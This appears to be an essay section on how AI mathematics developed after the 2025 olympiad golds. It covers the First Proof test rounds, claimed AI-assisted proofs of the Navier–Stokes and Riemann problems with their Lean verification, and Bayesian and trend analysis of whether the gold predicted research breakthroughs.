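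Alexander Wei, who led the work on OpenAI's gold-level model, told Sequoia Capital that a research breakthrough takes about 1,500 hours, compared with 1.5 for an olympiad problem, and that Millennium Prize problems had occupied whole fields for people's lifetimes. When the interviewer asked whether AI would be solving those a year later, he said they were "still very far away".

His colleague Noam Brown had some direct evidence of the gap. With every new reasoning model, a Stanford mathematician had asked him whether it could solve a particular hard problem. The model that reached gold couldn't solve it either, although it recognised that it had failed.

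### Research with help, and research without

Jung's forecast came true within about three months. Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, had started paying more attention to language models after the olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how he used ChatGPT in October 2025 to settle a question that had been open for 42 years.

The question was about Yurii Nesterov's method for finding the lowest point of a function. The method steps downhill, and it takes bigger steps if its earlier steps were big. This usually gets it to the bottom faster, but nobody had proved that it couldn't overshoot and swing back and forth forever. ChatGPT kept giving Ryu incorrect proofs that contained some correct steps. He picked out the correct steps and fed them back with a new prompt. After about 12 hours over three days, he had a proof for a simplified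 version, and the full proof took a few more days.

Ryu thought the result was good enough for a top optimisation journal, though not the most creative or complicated. It is weak evidence about what AI can do alone, because he checked every answer and decided what to keep.

A project called First Proof set out to test AI without such help. In a trial round in February 2026, entrants had a week to get their models to solve ten research questions, and the models solved more than half. Litt, who had been cautious the summer before, wrote afterwards that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer". But the organisers did not officially verify the round's results and could not check whether people had helped.

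They ran the second round themselves, as Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. Ten researchers each contributed a question they had solved in their own work but not yet published, so the answers couldn't be in any model's training data. Four systems worked on the questions with no human help, and 30 mathematicians assessed the answers.

The best system, from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology (ETH) in Zurich, solved six of the ten. It used a council of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to vet and improve ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working without a harness, came third. Three problems were not solved by any of the four systems. Johannes Schmitt, a member of the ETH team, said that in some cases the systems lacked one more unexpected idea, while in others they had the right plan but couldn't complete the details. Lauren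 Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems were further from anything in the literature, though not necessarily harder.

Several systems solved Problem 2 by adapting an earlier human proof of a similar result, in places copying its phrases line by line without citing it. This supports the worry that AI depends heavily on what people have already written. Olympiad problems draw on a small set of well-known methods, so a gold medal could not have shown how well a model would do on problems far from familiar material.

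Castelvecchi concludes that AI fell short of top mathematicians. That comparison favours people, because the organisers only used questions that a specialist had already solved. The ten questions came from a broad range of specialities, and hardly any mathematician could have answered six of them. The rules also allowed only publicly available models, which excluded Google's specialised system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Six out of ten is therefore best read as a minimum for what AI could do in June 2026. The month before, an OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Fortune (2026) lists that disproof among the results that followed the 2025 golds.

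### Two Millennium Prize problems

In September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The problem is whether the equations that describe fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's result shows that they can, because a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. According to Willison (2026), an unreleased model produced the solution.

Human mathematicians had already done much of the groundwork. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) pointed to two decades of significant progress and to proofs for similar, simpler problems, and said that OpenAI had picked this problem because it heard that people were close to a solution. Terence Tao, whom Willison quotes, worried about how such choices would affect mathematics. He argued that mathematicians have a reason to stop sharing promising ideas if a mere rumour that somebody is working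 on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it first.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which needs no outside force. Kai Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that it got little attention because Alpöge announced on the same day that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

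Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates the number of primes up to any number x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is a million when x is a trillion.

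In August, three months before the proof, a well-informed observer could see no sign that it was near. That month, Anthropic described asking Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude failed, but found a related result along the way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

Alpöge played a large part in the November proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account. He guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. An olympiad doesn't allow this kind of expert guidance. The proof shows what an expert and an AI could do together, but we don't know how far the AI would have got alone.

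The proof is also in a form that no olympiad coordinator could mark. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Alpöge's attempt at an English version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The English version was 25 times as long as the imaginary proof Joseph Myers had used to argue for using Lean in research.

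Lean users took a day to check it. They used four tests that Buzzard had published on his blog only nine days earlier, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, points out. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through them:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
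2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves the right statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with formal proofs that they can never accept a false one.

The first and third tests address the weakness in the olympiad results in Lean, where each company prepared its own version of the problems. Alpöge could not have worded the hypothesis to suit his proof, because the wording existed before he started.

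Although systems using Lean were not the first to reach gold in 2025, Lean was indispensable for the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody could have trusted such a long argument without a program to check it. AI mathematics still needed proof checkers for research, despite the golds.

### What the gold was worth as a predictor

The table compares what people said in the summer of 2025 with what happened.

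| Who | View in 2025 | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Junehyuk Jung | Mathematicians will use AI to crack unsolved research problems in under a year | Came true by October 2025 |
| Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus | AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year are "pure fantasy" | Arguably right about the year, but far too dismissive |
| Alexander Wei | Millennium Prize problems are "still very far away" | AI solved the first just over a year later |
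| Daniel Litt | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by AI is not clearly on the horizon | Alpöge and Claude found one after sixteen months |
| Kevin Buzzard | Olympiad success may not lead to progress in research | Progress followed, but he had ruled nothing out |

Wei was right on a narrow reading, since the interviewer had asked about the following summer and the Navier–Stokes result came weeks after it. But people who call something very far away usually mean longer than fourteen months. His remark fits Yudkowsky's 2021 complaint that sceptics are often still ruling out an achievement shortly before it happens. Litt's more careful wording holds up better because he had allowed that the obstacles might fall soon.

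A gold medal followed by theorems has happened only once, which isn't enough to conclude that the gold foretold them. Nobody can test whether the theorems would have come without the 2025 gold, and better training methods and more computing power may have produced both.

AI contributed to research before it reached gold. By late May 2025, two months before the contest, four mathematicians had tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and gradually improves programs, on 67 research problems. Quanta Magazine reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them and matched it for 36. Reaching gold also did not guarantee that AI could contribute to research, as the Stanford mathematician's problem showed. Still, competition and research ability overlap. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five leading journals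 accepted articles written by people that contained proofs by AxiomProver, which had solved all twelve Putnam problems.

The gold medal may have helped bring about the mathematical discoveries it seemed to predict. Quanta Magazine reports that the olympiad results led mathematicians who had dismissed AI models as too error-prone to begin experimenting with them. If so, some of the discoveries in the following months came from mathematicians using AI more, and could have been made earlier if they had tried.

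Bayes' rule limits how much the gold could have told anyone about the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose that just before the 2025 contest a reader gave AI a 1% chance of helping to prove it by the end of 2026, and accepted Manifold's 45% chance of a gold. Even if she was certain that any AI on course for the proof would reach gold first, a gold could only raise her estimate to

1% × 1 / 0.45 ≈ 2.2%

So Litt could have taken full account of the gold and still not expected a proof soon. A failure to win gold would have been more informative. Suppose a forecaster put the chance of the proof at 1% and the overall chance of missing gold at 55%. If she gave gold a 95% chance in the futures where the proof came, a miss would have cut her 1% estimate to 1% × 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09%.

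Extrapolating from the gold would not have given her the right date either. Wei's step from 1.5 hours to 1,500 is a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. People had compared the gold with METR's trend using doubling times of three months, 135 days and 210 days. At those rates, AI would have reached problems that take a researcher 1,500 hours in early 2028, spring 2029 or spring 2031, respectively.

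The mismatch arises partly because METR's trend takes a model's failures into account, whereas the famous theorems are successes that somebody chose to publish, sometimes after an expert had steered the work. Tao told Quanta Magazine in the spring of 2026 that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". First Proof's second round is the exception, because its organisers fixed the ten questions in advance and reported the four that the best system failed to solve.
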